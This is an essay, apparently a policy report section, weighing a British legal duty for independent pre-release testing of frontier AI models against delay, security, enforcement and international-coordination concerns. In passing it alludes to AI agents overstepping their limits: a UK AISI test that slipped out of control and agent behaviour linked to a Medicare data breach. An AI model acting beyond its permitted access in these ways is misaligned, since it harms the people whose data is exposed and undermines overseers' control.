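Release conditions are the harder of the two to write because they need a standard of safety. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute set out five tests for any British AI bill. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) lists some of them, including who decides what "safe AI" means and how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy. UK AISI's current evaluations can't show that a system is safe to deploy, because they can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

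At the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service), called for outside experts to test the most advanced models before the public can use them, and addressed developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She also asked that developers put defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and that a human stay at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy, according to Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*.

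Metreweli said, "Released models cannot be recalled." That is true of open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but criminals will still know about any software flaws they have already found with it. In either case, a test after release comes too late to prevent some of the harm.

Metreweli compared independent evaluation with the safety assessments in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The law requires aircraft makers and drug companies to undergo those assessments, but AI developers are free to decline Metreweli's request.

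She also put annual global AI spending at more than £2 trillion and UK AISI's annual funding at £80 million, or 0.004% as much. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the £2 trillion goes on chips and buildings. Still, a right to test every frontier model would achieve little without enough skilled people to do the testing.

Some developers already allow more than any law requires. Lin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let six METR researchers see roughly as much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR doesn't need the company's permission to publish what it finds, although Anthropic can make it withhold certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. The public may learn more from this arrangement than from the EU's, under which most information goes to officials, but Anthropic's competitors don't have to adopt it.

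### The business secretary's reply

On 6 December, the day after Metreweli's speech, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to let independent testers examine models before release. In a BBC interview reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), he said he feared that Britain might take "a legal step" and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

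California has a disclosure law and Australia plans to require independent assessment, so the claim that no single country could pass such a law is literally wrong. Reynolds presumably meant that no country could slow the race between the US and China by itself, which is true. But requiring access for testers needn't slow development much. He seems to have been answering supporters of a pause as well as supporters of such a law, since Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had called on the same programme for a pause in AI training.

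Officials feared that a new regulator could make UK AISI lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Britain could then gain a legal right to examine models when they went on sale but no longer see them several weeks earlier. This objection is more serious than Reynolds's for anyone who wants more transparency.

The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, but UK AISI most wants to see models before they go on sale.

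Reynolds was firmer than Narayan, the AI minister. In July Narayan told MPs that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Reynolds's interview is the best guide to the policy in December, but ministers have changed their position on AI law several times.

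### Has regulation delayed new models?

The best evidence on Reynolds's warning is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model was released in the UK and the EU later than in the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

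| Compared with the US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15% | About 26% |
| Longest wait for the model ranked highest at the time | None | 71 days |

The 71-day wait was for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU could use the model through its programming interface as soon as Americans could. Users in Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

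Regulation seems to have caused most of the delays. The researchers tentatively named it as the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, or 82%. (They appear to have counted a model twice if it was late in both markets, because 7% and 11% of 375 add up to about 67.) In nine cases the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited support for a language. Companies have a motive to blame regulators when a product isn't ready, and researchers who rely on public sources can't fully correct for that.

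Where the law delayed AI releases in Europe, it was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026) made the same point in the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (the GDPR is the EU's data protection law). GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

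British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators being slow to explain how the law applied to language models. A regulator that says early and clearly what a testing law requires may therefore cause fewer delays than another regulator with much the same statute.

Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access, and uses it to argue against new powers over AI companies. The figure is weak evidence of what those powers would do, because the delays came mostly from rules on personal data and none came from a compulsory government safety test. The delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, even though the AI Act's duties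 had applied in the EU since August 2025.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should still be "calibrated to the risk" that regulatory barriers will delay access to the latest models. GovAI also suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier than European regulation. The study counts releases to customers, so it doesn't show whether the officials are right to worry about UK AISI's early access.

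A compulsory test could delay releases in a way that data protection law doesn't. Suppose Britain required 30 days of testing before a model went on sale. A developer could launch in the US on the first day of testing and leave British customers to wait. Most offices could manage without a new model for a month, but a security team might not. Smith notes that in October 2026 somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70% of websites. During the wait, attackers abroad could use the new model to search for similar flaws before British defenders had access to it.

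Parliament could reduce the harm from delay by letting defenders use a model during the tests. British testers could instead work during the 30 days when American officials may already be reviewing the model. This would add no delay but would need American agreement.

### What happens when a tester becomes an enforcer?

UK AISI receives more than access to models. For example, Anthropic chose to show the institute's researchers unfinished safeguards. If those researchers could fine Anthropic, the company's lawyers would probably want to read everything before its engineers sent it.

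In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, opposes turning UK AISI into a regulator because developers would trust it less, but accepts that Britain may eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI.

ControlAI instead proposes making UK AISI itself an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. This would let the people who best understood a test decide what to do about the result, and the government wouldn't have to recruit two teams from a small pool of experts. The institute would also depend less on companies' goodwill. Some analysts already see the institutes' relationship with industry as a risk to their impartiality, according to a report summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon.

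US aviation is a well-known example of keeping the collection of safety reports separate from the power to punish. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots didn't trust it, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The FAA kept its power to punish pilots, and it learned more because NASA received the reports.

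This would be harder to copy in AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could often guess which company an anonymous report was about. And if testers found that a company was about to release a dangerous model, complete separation would stop them from telling the only body that could block the release, recreating the gap the Ada Lovelace Institute wants to close.

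A law could specify which findings testers must pass on. It could let them keep a weakness confidential while the developer fixed it, but require them to tell the regulator if the developer planned to release the model with a serious danger unresolved. A developer that intended to fix its model's faults would then lose little by being candid about them. Australia's plan to have one body assess models and another enforce the rules could work like this, though the government hasn't said what its institute would have to pass on.

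Cooperation between countries creates the same difficulty. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on how the EU AI Office and UK AISI might work together, recommends that they coordinate some aspects of evaluations and share information on incidents, but work separately where confidentiality requires it. Anything UK AISI told the EU AI Office about a model could contribute to a fine, so developers would want to know who else reads UK AISI's reports.

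### More testers, more ways to leak

Anyone who can examine an unreleased model in depth is a target for people who want to steal it. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert of the defence think tank RUSI, examines the dangers of such access, which include theft of a developer's intellectual property, tampering with the model and attacks by state-sponsored hackers. Hurel says these dangers remain "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

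The security concern is sound, even though Google supported the report and developers have an interest in limiting access. UK AISI's accident in July 2026 showed that even an expert government laboratory can lose control of a test. If ten countries each compelled a developer to supply a version of its model without safeguards, a thief could steal it by breaking into whichever country's laboratory was least careful.

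Testers can limit the danger by using a remote connection or by working on the developer's premises, as Burnham has suggested independent experts might do. A law could let one country accept another's tests, so that fewer people needed access. That would also save money, but a government that relied on another country's test would lose its own check on the result.

### What can a small market enforce?

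A foreign developer obeys a country's law mainly because it has something to lose there. Suppose a company earns 4% of its £20 billion annual revenue in Britain. Leaving would cost it £800 million a year in revenue. If a testing law cost it £10 million a year, it would almost certainly stay. It might leave if it thought the tests could expose its model weights to theft, or that 20 other countries would copy the law.

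Italy has shown that a medium-sized country can get an AI company to disclose some information without permanently losing its service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after publishing more information about how it used personal data and giving people a way to object.

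Canada had mixed results with a law that made large platforms pay news publishers. In 2023 Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta refused and removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Meta could drop news from its social networks more easily than Google could drop it from its search engine. A frontier developer might likewise keep offering its ordinary chatbot in Britain but withhold a specialised cyber model that has few British customers but worries the government most.

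Britain can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its laws. When the US restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, users in allied countries lost access without warning until the controls ended on 1 July, according to a University of Surrey press release (2026). Having no frontier AI law at the time did not protect Britain. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the American order may be the start of a wider trend.

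University of Oxford researchers told MPs in July that the UK could not rely on continued access. The next day, a Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Having data centres on British soil doesn't solve the problem, because foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the computing equipment in them. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, said in a University of Oxford account that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access. A British regulator that threatened a large American company would have to consider how the company or the US government might respond.

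Several countries acting together would have more influence. The Oxford researchers propose working with other technologically advanced "middle powers", including Canada. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The Surrey press release recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government would address the September dispute directly, though a later administration could break it.

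Britain could also start by asking for copies of the documents that developers already send to the EU AI Office. This would create very little extra work for companies, so a threat to leave Britain over it wouldn't be very believable.

### What can compulsion do about open-weight models?

Testers can download an open-weight model once it is released, so they don't need a power to compel access then. Before release, the power would be more valuable than it would be for a closed model, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded if a later test reveals a danger.

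The power would also be hardest to use here. Chinese companies develop many of the leading open-weight models and may have little business in Britain or Australia. In August 2026 Alibaba said that people around the world had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. A regulator might be able to fine Alibaba, which sells other products in many countries. It would have much less leverage over a small laboratory that only posted a model online.

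Under the EU AI Act, open models with systemic risk are not exempt from the safety duties, and the Commission can order a recall. A recall might remove a model from European websites but not from the computers of people who already have it.

Governments have more power over the organisations that host and use open-weight models. They could require a cloud company or a bank to test such a model before putting it into service. This would make customers safer, but it would not affect a criminal running the model on his own machine.

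Strict rules for closed models might push customers towards open-weight ones, whose safeguards are easier to remove. But testing closed models also gives early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If testers find a new ability in a closed model in December, defenders can expect a model with a similar ability to become available for anyone to download between April and July.

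Western governments would probably need China's cooperation to test Chinese open-weight models before release. Metreweli said Britain and China could agree on testing and evaluation, incident reporting and crisis hotlines.

### Five designs compared

A government can require transparency in several ways, which differ in what they reveal and how much they cost.

| Design | What outsiders would learn | Main cost or weakness |
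|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | How the company says it tests its models and limits their risks | Cheap, but the company writes the account |
| Duty to report incidents | What has already gone wrong, often in confidence | The company has to notice the incident and recognise it as one |
| Right to test | What independent testers find in the model | Needs scarce experts and strong security; may delay release |
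| Licence to release | Whatever the regulator wants to know before it decides | Delay, and officials must define "safe enough" |
| International agreement | Whatever the member countries agree to share | Slow, and needs national laws to bind companies |

A duty to publish would matter mainly if a company stopped writing system cards, or if a new competitor never started writing them. A government could enforce the duty with a few lawyers, because anyone can see whether a document exists. Checking whether the document is accurate requires evidence from another source.

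Incident reports would have helped Australia in 2026, because OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach weeks before Services Australia did. They cost relatively little and don't delay model releases. The difficulty is deciding which near misses to count as incidents, as California's law shows.

A right to test would supply the independent evidence only if the law defined the test well. eWeek notes that lawmakers would have to decide whether a test covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Testers who saw only a base model answering questions might have missed the behaviour that caused trouble in the Medicare breach and in UK AISI's own accident. The law would also have to say how long testers get and whether they receive a version without classifiers. Otherwise a developer could comply by giving testers a slow connection to the finished product two days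 before launch.

Licensing would give a regulator the most leverage, like the FDA's over drug companies. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the US government has since become much more concerned about overregulation. Licensing also tends to favour large companies, which can afford the process more easily than newcomers. A licence to release a model would not cover the developer's internal use of it, which may be the more dangerous stage for some risks, according to Anthropic.

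These designs work better together. Testers can check whether a company's published framework matches what its model does, and they can learn from incident reports which tests they should have run. A country with a small budget could reasonably start with publication and incident reports, and use its few experts to test the models that look most dangerous based on those documents.

### The Manchester Compact

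The British government prefers an international agreement to a British law on testing. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter. He hopes to agree it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, but other governments have yet to negotiate its terms.

The G20 is a sensible place to try. Its members include the US, China, the EU and Australia, so an agreement there could cover nearly every frontier developer. A company couldn't avoid the rules by leaving one market, which would answer much of Reynolds's objection. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, either the US or China could insist on wording too weak to constrain its own companies.

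Metreweli's comparison with aviation suggests that the compact would also need national laws to enforce it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common safety standards but can't ground an aircraft. Each member country writes the standards into its own law and relies on its own regulator to enforce them. Independent verification of AI models would work in much the same way, so even Reynolds's preferred route would probably still require a British statute.

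He could still argue for agreeing the standards first, because one common test would cost developers less than 20 different ones. The government has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations finish. Parliament could also legislate now for a power to test, and let ministers bring it into force once enough other countries had agreed to do the same. Britain would then avoid acting alone and wouldn't have to start drafting a law after the compact was signed.
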